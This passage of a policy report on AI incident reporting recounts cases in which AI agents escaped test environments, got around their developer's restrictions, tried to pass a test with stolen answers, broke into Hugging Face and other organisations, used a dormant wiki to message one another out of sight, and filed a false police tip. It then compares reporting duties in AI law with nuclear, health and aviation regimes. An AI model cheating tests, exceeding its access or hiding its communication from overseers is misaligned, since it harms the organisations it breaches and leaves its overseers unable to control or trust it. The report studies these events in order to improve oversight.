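| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects the breach and announces it on 16 July |
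| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity | OpenAI's investigators |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the breach | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Hugging Face therefore did not learn whose agents had attacked it until a week after the intrusion ended, by which time it had already found the breach itself. OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face the same day, then told the public the next day.

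The earlier delay is more troubling. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, which relied on a conference talk by OpenAI staff in early August, concluded that the company's monitoring had missed the agents' behaviour until an outage exposed it about two months later. According to the technical report published on 26 August, however, a team had noticed the behaviour in late May, and a monitoring tool had raised an alert in June. Yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Better monitoring alone would not fix this, because staff had the information but did not treat it as an incident that others needed to know about.

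### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Californian law probably did not require the incident to be reported. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53. Three require at least bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

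The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but Arnold and Llerena note that this could count either as deception or as using every available means to solve the task. The exception for evaluations seemed less of an obstacle, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to include an attack on a real company. The final condition was the hardest to meet, because the breach did limited financial damage and fell far short of what counts as catastrophic under the law. California reached the same conclusion, saying that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

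Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that this kind of trigger makes developers reach a conclusion about an incident before they have to report it. A developer may need a long investigation to establish whether a model was being deceptive or whether an event points to catastrophe, and authorities want reports partly so that they can help answer those questions. Even where SB 53 applies, the developer has to include little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description.

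European law is less clear on whether the breach was a serious incident. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the copying of four private code repositories is hard to classify as serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta therefore doubt that the breach meets the Act's definition. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, expressly lists such breaches.

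Whether the reporting duty applies may also depend on which model was responsible. Küsters points out that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that the reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that it never intended to release. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, which would hardly include an escape from a closed environment. However, act legal reads the Code's commitment on incidents as covering a model's whole lifecycle, which would include internal testing.

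In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that similar events in future may not be. The breach involved both a research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does not describe as internal-only. If only the research model had been involved, the argument that the Act didn't apply would have been stronger, although the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same.

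OpenAI did inform the AI Office. An unsigned report, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew. The Office gained its enforcement powers two days later and sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers have responded that the research exemption puts testing outside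 the Office's authority, so the investigation may settle the legal question that the breach raised.

### When the clock starts

If the rules had covered the breach, each deadline would still have depended on when OpenAI became aware of a reportable event, so the table shows the deadlines for four possible dates. New York's law was not yet in force, so its column is hypothetical.

| OpenAI becomes aware when | New York, 72 hours | EU Code, 5 days | California, 15 days |
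|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees agents on the internet (26 May) | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| On-call staff trace the alert (27 June) | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| Responders find the takeover of Artifactory (5 July) | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI makes the link to Hugging Face (20 July) | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. A report about the takeover of Artifactory, sent on the last day the Code would allow, would have reached the AI Office on 10 July. It is far from certain that the Office would have acted within a day, or that a takeover of OpenAI's own software counts as a serious breach. But the timing of a report depends heavily on which event is classified as reportable. Starting the clock on 5 July instead of 20 July would bring the report forward by 15 days, whereas replacing California's deadline with New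 York's would bring it forward by 12.

OpenAI's handling of another case shows how the way a company classifies an incident can delay a report. In spring 2026, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, weeks after its leaders had learned of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident but regarded the wiki as closer to a research finding. OpenAI argued that neither it nor the field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

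That argument is partly right. The Code has one deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach and another for serious harm to property, but it is hard to say which applies when agents occupy an abandoned website and nobody can identify a loss. OpenAI did eventually file a report with the Commission, but a Commission spokesman would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The public therefore can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of another incident, known as RubyGems, and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

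### Incidents found late

All these deadlines depend on the developer noticing the incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered the agents on the German wiki.

Anthropic's disclosures raise the same problem. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, the company disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave them internet access. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October, covered less dramatic behaviour on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police website to submit a false tip about unsolved murders.

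The police had marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic judged the overall impact of these actions to be minimal. But the company took about two months to find and report the tip, a delay the Philadelphia police called "unacceptable". None of the laws in the table would have shortened that delay. The tip caused none of the harms they list, and even if it had, a 72-hour deadline would have started only when Anthropic noticed the tip. A police force can easily discard one false tip, but it would struggle if agents sent thousands and their developer found out two months later.

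A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident can favour companies that monitor their models poorly, because they will notice fewer incidents. To counter this, the Code commits signatories to look for incidents in outside sources, such as media reports and research papers. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents to California's emergency services office, which would give researchers like those who found the wiki an official place to report. Neither measure replaces a requirement that developers keep records of what their agents do on outside systems and check them promptly.

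Companies have also been slow to disclose incidents they have discovered. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

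### Near misses and internal use

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The events inside OpenAI between May and early July fit that description, and most of them involved models that the public could not use. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should report such events to authorities. If developers report only mass deaths and enormous damage, governments will learn little beyond what is already in the news. Developers also tend to run their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so the earliest evidence of a new danger is likely to appear inside the company. Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports on anything likely to change the government's view of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, advanced biological or hacking abilities, and security failures.

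OpenAI has moved towards this position. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also burden smaller competitors. That may be true, but it concerns who should bear the duty, not whether the information is useful.

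The most practical objection is the number of reports. Agents often try things that they shouldn't during training, and a company that reported every blocked attempt to reach the internet could send thousands of reports a week. The EU unit enforcing the rules had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web. Staff who must read every trivial report are more likely to overlook an important one. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for events that need no urgent response, in which companies could combine and anonymise cases. Under the Code, which contains a small version of this idea, signatories are supposed to include any related pattern of near misses when they report a serious incident, but by then the incident has already happened.

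Companies also worry about legal exposure. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, warns clients that failing to report under the AI Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and that affected users may bring civil claims. Reporting carries legal risks too. The Commission has stated that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a claimant could still use the facts in it. American states began demanding documents from OpenAI soon after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now face an investigation after volunteering information to the AI Office. A company that concludes that disclosure invites investigation may look less hard for problems or describe them more vaguely.

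This worry is a better reason to protect companies that report promptly than to narrow the duty to report. Arnold and Llerena observe that when reporting is voluntary, companies that report attract more scrutiny than those that don't. A legal duty removes some of that disadvantage because every company has to report. But if the duty covers only what a company finds in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, a company could avoid reporting by testing less.

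An early report may also describe a flaw that attackers could still use. On 6 July, for instance, OpenAI told JFrog about a weakness in Artifactory, which many other companies run. A leak from a regulator at that point could have exposed all of them. To reduce this risk, the first notice can give only the date, the model, the kind of system affected and a contact. The company can supply technical details, such as how the attack works, once a fix is available.

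Requiring urgent notices only for a narrow set of incidents would avoid much of the burden. A rule could require developers to report within days whenever a model gains unauthorized access to someone else's computer system. Staff can usually check this from records, without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone or how close the world came to catastrophe. The rule would cover the incidents involving Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the companies that Claude and Gemini broke into. It would not cover the false police tip, which developers could include in a periodic report.

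OpenAI has started publishing near misses voluntarily. On 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour it had seen over the previous six months. Publication lets other developers look for the same behaviour in their own models. However, the company decides which cases qualify and when to release them, and the framework gives no authority a right to see the cases it doesn't publish.

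### What happens to a report

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concluded that California needs to ensure its government receives enough information about serious incidents. Passing that information on is just as important. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year. The law requires companies to report so little that the first summaries may be nearly empty, and an annual summary comes too late to serve as a warning.

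Inside the EU, national authorities that learn of a serious incident involving a high-risk system must immediately notify the Commission. For general-purpose models, the AI Office receives reports directly. But none of these rules requires the Office to alert a government outside the EU. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with authorities in other countries with which they have confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States sign such an agreement, partly because the AI Office may soon know more about American companies' incidents than American officials do.

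The American state laws are no better in this respect. California is allowed to pass reports to the federal government, but it has no duty to do so or to warn other countries. Some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. The Paris Call contains no promise to share such warnings, and no treaty on early warning covers AI.

A government can therefore depend entirely on the developer for a warning, as Australia did in the Medicare portal breach. If OpenAI had reported the breach to officials in Brussels or Sacramento on the first day, none of these rules would have required them to share the report.

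## Duties to warn other countries: nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Two older agreements require governments to warn one another of dangers that may cross their borders, a duty that AI law lacks. One covers nuclear accidents and the other covers disease outbreaks. States accepted each agreement after a government had kept an emergency from its neighbours, and several later disasters have tested whether governments report when doing so could hurt their own interests.

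### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities began evacuating the nearest town on Sunday afternoon but told no foreign government. On Monday morning, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. Staff at first suspected a leak at their own plant. After other Swedish stations also measured raised radiation, experts used the wind direction to trace it to the Soviet Union. Officials in Moscow told Swedish diplomats they knew of no accident.

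At about nine in the evening on 28 April 1986, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, a presenter on Soviet television news read out a few sentences admitting an accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not speak about it publicly until 14 May.

No treaty on notification existed, so the Soviet Union had not broken one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, had issued only voluntary guidelines, in 1985, on what a state should tell its neighbours after a radioactive release.

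### What the 1986 convention requires

Governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl accident. It took effect on 27 October, thirty days after the first three states had agreed to be bound.

The text published by the Centre for International Law sets three conditions for the duty to notify. The accident must involve a reactor, waste store, shipment or other listed activity under a state's jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

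The state must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA, and every country that the release may physically affect, what happened, when and where. The IAEA passes the notice on to its members and to other international organisations. The state must also promptly supply whatever information it has on the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather forecast, monitoring results, and the measures it is taking to protect people outside the site. It must keep sending updates until the emergency ends. Every party keeps a contact point that can be reached at any hour, and the IAEA keeps a list of these contact points.

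The convention requires a state to warn its neighbours once a release of radioactive material is likely, even if no harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer in most cases has to report only after someone has been injured. The convention also makes the state responsible for warning others about accidents at private companies, so a government needs domestic rules that require operators to report accidents to it first.

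Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, much depends on the judgement of the state that had the accident. The convention requires notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and it does not specify the radiation level at which a release becomes significant. The IAEA cannot declare that an accident qualifies or order a state to report one. The process for settling disputes is too slow to get a neighbour a warning while it is still useful. The neighbour can ask for consultations and, after a year without agreement, go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other state has opted out of both.

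In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. No state reported an accident. Masson and colleagues (2019), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia runs a large reprocessing plant, but the plant's owner denied responsibility. Because the levels in Europe were harmless, Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply. European countries could detect the release themselves, but they could not make the responsible state explain it.

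### Fukushima

Japan did not hide the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, which began with an earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011. Within about 90 minutes of the earthquake, the IAEA had received a warning from its own seismic safety centre and was in contact with the Japanese regulator. Television crews also filmed one of the explosions, so other governments could learn of the accident without a formal notice.

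Other countries needed details about the 2011 Fukushima accident, and those came slowly. Within days, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked Japan for faster and fuller information and flew to Tokyo to press for it. Japan rated the accident at 4 on the seven-point international scale on 12 March, raised it to 5 on 18 March, and did not raise it to 7, the same as Chernobyl, until 12 April. On 4 April, the plant's operator began releasing about 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no proper warning. In a June report to the IAEA, the Japanese government conceded that its early communication had been inadequate, including its advance notice to neighbours about the water.

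Some of the delay was unavoidable, because the tsunami had cut power to the instruments and the operator did not know the state of the reactors. The convention allows for this by requiring only information "as then available". The IAEA mostly relayed what Japan had confirmed, while governments deciding whether to evacuate their citizens from Tokyo wanted to know what might happen next. In September 2011, the IAEA's members told it to provide its own analysis and forecasts in future emergencies, but they did not give it power to demand the data it would need.

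### How a country reports an outbreak

The current International Health Regulations, which date from 2005, bind nearly every country in the world. The previous version covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report SARS to the World Health Organization (WHO) when the disease appeared in southern China in November 2002. China did not report it until the following February.

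The 2005 text replaced the short list of diseases with a set of questions, so that it would also cover an illness nobody had seen before. A government has to notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of them:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

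For four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, a government must report even a single case, and the questions do not apply. The fourth question is odd because it requires a government to treat expected punishment by other countries as a reason to report an outbreak.

The steps and time limits in the following table come from the current text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

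| Who acts | What they do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Local health workers | Detect illness or deaths "above expected levels" and report them upwards | Immediately |
| Regional health office, where there is one | Confirms the event and passes urgent ones to the national level | Immediately |
| National authority | Assesses each urgent report | 48 hours |
| National focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any time | Notifies WHO if the event qualifies | 24 hours after the assessment |
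| WHO, if it hears of an event from another source | Asks the government to verify it | None |
| The government that WHO has asked | Replies and supplies what it knows | 24 hours |
| WHO and the government, if they disagree on whether there is an international emergency | Consult; after that, a committee of experts gives advice and WHO's director-general decides | 48 hours for the consultation |

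On this timetable, WHO should learn of an outbreak within three days of the first urgent report to the national authority. The steps before that report are the most likely to fail. Their only deadline is "immediately", and a local official can stop a report from reaching anyone who would have to act on it.

The biggest difference from the nuclear convention is that WHO may use unofficial reports, such as a newspaper article, a doctor's message or a tip from another government. When WHO asks about such a report, the state concerned has a day to answer. Governments are also supposed to tell WHO within 24 hours if they find evidence, such as a sick traveller, of a health risk in another country. A state that stays silent therefore has less control over what WHO knows, although WHO must try to verify an unofficial report before acting on it.

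In return, the regulations give some protection to states that come forward. WHO generally cannot share a government's notification with other countries until certain conditions are met, for example that the disease is spreading internationally or that local control measures are likely to fail. It can still send other governments, in confidence, the information they need to respond to a risk.

### The first month of COVID-19

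The regulations had their most important test in Wuhan.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause, and copies leak online |
| 31 December | The commission publishes a bulletin on 27 cases, and WHO's office in China finds it on the internet |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | China gives WHO information on 44 cases |
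| 5 January | WHO alerts all its members and publishes its first notice |
| 11 January | A Chinese laboratory publishes the virus's genome |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22 and 23 January | WHO's emergency committee meets and cannot agree |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |

WHO learned of the outbreak from a public web page and from disease-tracking services that had picked up the leak, before any notification from the Chinese government. The rule on unofficial reports worked as its drafters had hoped. China then took about two days to answer a WHO request that it should have answered within one day.

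The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reviewed this record in *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic* (2021). It found that doctors in Wuhan recognised an unusual cluster quickly, but that the formal procedures for notifying, verifying and declaring an emergency were much too slow for a respiratory virus. It also found that WHO could have declared the emergency at the meeting of 22 January. The panel thought the regulations tended to hold WHO back, and recommended letting WHO publish information without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice.

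The panel was just as critical of most governments for doing little in February 2020, after WHO had issued its highest alert. Many did not use the time they had, though earlier notice would have given them more.

### The amendments of 2024

WHO's members adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024, which took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Four countries that had rejected an earlier change to the timetable had another year. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations.

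The changes to reporting are smaller, and several change only one verb. A government that lacks the information to complete its assessment "should" now keep WHO informed, where the earlier text said "may". If a state refuses WHO's offer to help assess a serious risk, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other countries, which was previously optional. But the text does not give WHO the two powers that the panel most wanted. WHO still has to seek verification and take the state's views into account before it shares information, and it cannot send investigators without consent.

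Some governments rejected even these amendments. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, credits the United States with setting the reform in motion. *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, records that the United States and forty other members first proposed revisions more than two years before the vote. After a change of president, the United States formally rejected the amendments in July 2025 (RNZ, 2025). The Italian news agency 9colonne, in *WHO*, quotes the American health secretary and secretary of state, who said that the amendments "risk undermining our sovereign right to determine our own health policy". Italy also rejected the amendments.

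The text gives this objection little support. It defines WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice and keeps a clause on each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The rejection still helps show what a government will accept, since these were modest changes to a system the United States had followed for two decades.

### Why governments wait

A country that reports an outbreak can lose trade and tourism within days. *Impediments to Global Surveillance of Infectious Diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000) documents how other countries restricted trade and travel well beyond what WHO had advised after Peru reported cholera in 1991 and India reported plague in 1994. Governments also fear being blamed at home for letting the event happen and abroad for the damage it does.

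A simple calculation shows how these costs interact with the chance of discovery. Suppose that a government which reports loses L to restrictions and gains H in foreign help. If it hides the event, other countries find out with probability p, impose the same restrictions and add a further penalty F, in lost trust for example. Reporting costs L − H, and hiding costs p(L + F) on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper when

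p > (L − H) / (L + F)

With invented values of 10 for L, 1 for H and 5 for F, the government reports only if it expects at least a 60% chance of discovery. Raising foreign help (H) to 4 lowers that threshold to 40%, as does halving the restrictions (L) to 5 while keeping H at 1. The formula leaves out the harm that an outbreak does at home while the government waits, which is often the best reason to report early.

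A duty to warn treats the government as a single actor, but the person who first learns of the danger usually has different interests from the ministry that has to report it. After SARS, China built an online system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing, so that local politicians could not block the reports. According to a *New York Times* investigation of March 2020, hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local health officials instead of using the system, and the national authorities learned of the outbreak from leaked notices. On 3 January 2020, Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues online. A treaty that requires the national government to notify WHO within 24 hours does not change the incentives of people who expect to get into trouble for telling that government.

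### What happened when southern Africa reported Omicron

South Africa told WHO on 24 November 2021 that its scientists had found a worrying new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron. It announced the finding publicly the next day, and that evening Britain said it would close its border to most travellers from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. By 28 November, WHO had counted 56 countries with new travel measures. WHO had advised against blanket bans. The International Health Regulations require governments that go beyond WHO's advice to justify the decision, but governments face no penalty if they fail to do so.

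The South African foreign ministry said that the travel bans were akin to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. The complaint was fair, because governments had singled out the countries that looked for Omicron and reported it. The variant was already in Europe when Europe closed its borders to southern Africa. Dutch laboratories later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported it.

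It is harder to show that such penalties deter reporting. South African scientists announced two more variants in April 2022, but the country's independent scientific community would probably have published in any case. If a government learned from the episode to look less carefully, there would be no record of what it missed.

Some governments want to reward reporting as well as protect it. WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in 2025 and are still negotiating an annex to it. Under the annex, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would get access to the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. The annex would raise H in the formula above. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), members aim to finish it by May 2027. The slow progress suggests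 that rich countries find it easier to agree on a duty to warn than on what they owe the country that warns them.

### What carries over to AI

Several authors have proposed using these agreements as models for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, draws lessons from both. The essay *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* also cites them, and recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as an AI emergency, who would coordinate the response and which channels they would use.

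The standing contact point is the easiest feature to copy. When OpenAI warned Australia about the breach of its Medicare portal, it wrote to a general public inbox; a published list of contacts would have prevented this. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes such contacts inside each country, with designated people at AI companies and at a government agency, and 24-hour emergency telephone lines. Between countries, Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, argues for a direct link between the two governments. Chatham House suggests that the UN's office for digital technology could write protocols for cross-border incidents without waiting for a treaty. None of these measures requires states to agree on what counts as dangerous AI, but they only help if someone decides to use them.

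A trigger is harder to design. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out one for international use, based partly on the rule that countries must always report certain diseases. Three kinds of event would be escalated immediately, even if nobody had yet been harmed: a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's parameters, and a developer's loss of control over a model. Escalation of any other event would depend on how severe the harm is, whether several countries are needed to contain it, and whether the event shares a cause with earlier incidents.

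They then tried the framework on ten real or adapted incidents. Five would have led to an international response and two to a lower-level alert. The other three, including an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, would have led to neither. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. It worked less well on harm that builds up from many small cases, like the sexualised fake images that the chatbot Grok generated at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The framework covered those images only when they were treated as a cluster.

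Some AI harms are ongoing and have no clear start. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking in their use of ChatGPT. A duty to warn that is triggered by cross-border harm would apply either all the time or never. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud. The health regulations already require something similar, since local health workers have to report illness above the level expected for the time and place. AI has no comparable baseline because companies define and count these harms differently.

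Both treaties depend most on evidence outside the country concerned, which AI incidents may not leave. Radiation drifts and infected people travel, but if an AI agent evades monitoring inside its developer's network, or a thief copies a model, other countries may have nothing to measure. Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer may see the dangerous event but not the harm it leads to, while the victims see only the harm. In the calculation above, with a one-in-ten chance of discovery, a self-interested government would report only if foreign help made up for 8.5 of the 10 units it would lose by reporting.

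However, outsiders can notice agents once they act on other people's computers, as happened at Hugging Face and on the German wiki. Victims still may not be able to tell who is responsible. Hugging Face had no evidence equivalent to the wind patterns that led Swedish experts to the Soviet Union.

WHO's procedure for unofficial reports looks like the most useful practice to borrow, because it does not depend on a network of measuring instruments. An international contact body could accept a report from a victim, researcher, employee or independent evaluator, send it to the government of the suspected developer's home country, and expect an answer within a day. That government would need legal power to get the answer from the company. The EU's AI Office has such a power over models on the European market, but no international body can put the request to the US or Chinese government.

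For AI, the rule about which state must report would need to change. Under the health regulations, a government reports events within its territory. But an AI agent from a Californian company could run on servers in Ireland and disable a hospital in Belgium. The nuclear convention's rule fits better. It covers private organisations under a state's "jurisdiction or control", so it would put the duty on the government best placed to question the developer. Ireland and Belgium could still pass on what they knew, as governments do when they find a disease that came from abroad.

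Time limits would also need to be shorter. The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. If the American government had learned of it on the first day and used the full 72 hours that the health regulations allow, it would have sent its warning on 14 July. The intrusion would have been over by then, though other companies could still have checked for the same weakness.

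Those who report AI incidents need protection at least as much as those who report outbreaks or nuclear accidents, because early notice carries security and legal risks. The health regulations' rule that WHO initially keeps most notifications confidential could be adapted to AI fairly easily. Offers of help would be harder to adapt. A poor country with an outbreak needs laboratories and medicines, but a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would not need a foreign government's engineers to investigate its own model. It might value a promise that regulators in other countries would be more lenient if it reported promptly, or that other developers would share what they knew about similar failures.

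The World Internet Conference doubts that existing models can simply be copied for AI, because AI systems are autonomous, keep changing and affect many sectors at once. Those differences are reasons to change what triggers a warning, but they don't count against the duty to warn itself. The Conference proposes a monitoring network under the United Nations, in which companies and governments would proactively disclose dangerous capabilities and incidents. But proactive disclosure failed after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and radiation measurements in other countries made up for it.

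The nuclear convention offers an encouraging precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union both signed it on the day it opened for signature, during the Cold War. It required them only to give notice of certain accidents, which their neighbours' instruments would probably detect anyway, and it imposed no inspections or penalties. A comparable agreement on AI would have the best chance if it started with incidents in which a model has already reached computers in another country, since those are the hardest for a government to keep secret.

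## Confidential information-sharing bodies in aviation, nuclear power, cybersecurity and AI

A government can warn other countries only about dangers it knows of, but companies and their staff often hold the first evidence and have reasons not to publish it. Information-sharing bodies collect this evidence in confidence, mostly as reports of near misses and weaknesses. Their analysts remove names, look for patterns across many reports and send warnings to everyone who might face the same problem.

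Aviation and nuclear power set up confidential information-sharing bodies after disasters that an earlier warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators were misled into cutting back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but it didn't. Eighteen months after the Davis-Besse incident, a similar sequence of events partly melted a reactor at Three Mile Island.

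### Reporting mistakes to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports, and the FAA has paid for the work ever since.

Anyone who works in American aviation can write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). At least two analysts read each report, and one may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name and puts anonymous versions of selected reports in a public database. If a report describes a fixable problem, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else is responsible. It also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports.

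The FAA may not use a report filed with NASA to punish the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation. However, it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had no violation in the past five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the name attached.

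NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year and says that it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The number of reports is good evidence that reporters trust NASA. The effect of the reporting on safety is harder to isolate. For almost 16 years from February 2009, no accident on an American passenger airline killed more than one person, but aircraft and training had improved too.

NASA can send an alert but cannot make anyone act on it. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of more than 15,000 close encounters between airliners and helicopters around the airport over a little more than three years. The FAA had access to the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

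### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

Accident investigations follow different rules, set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The annex makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built or registered, or where its operator is based, may send representatives. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a public final report within a year. They must work separately from any court case, and states must generally keep witness statements and cockpit recordings out of other proceedings.

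Courts and regulators can still use their own evidence to hold people responsible. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in 2018, Indonesian investigators published a report on the design, certification, maintenance and crew failures that contributed to the crash. American prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the FAA, and in January 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve the charge.

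The separation isn't perfect, since states can opt out of individual provisions and prosecutors in some countries have seized flight recorders. But AI has no public body whose only job is to find out what went wrong. The EU's AI Office is investigating the break-ins of summer 2026, but it can also fine the companies it questions, which gives them a reason to be guarded.

### Peer review in nuclear power

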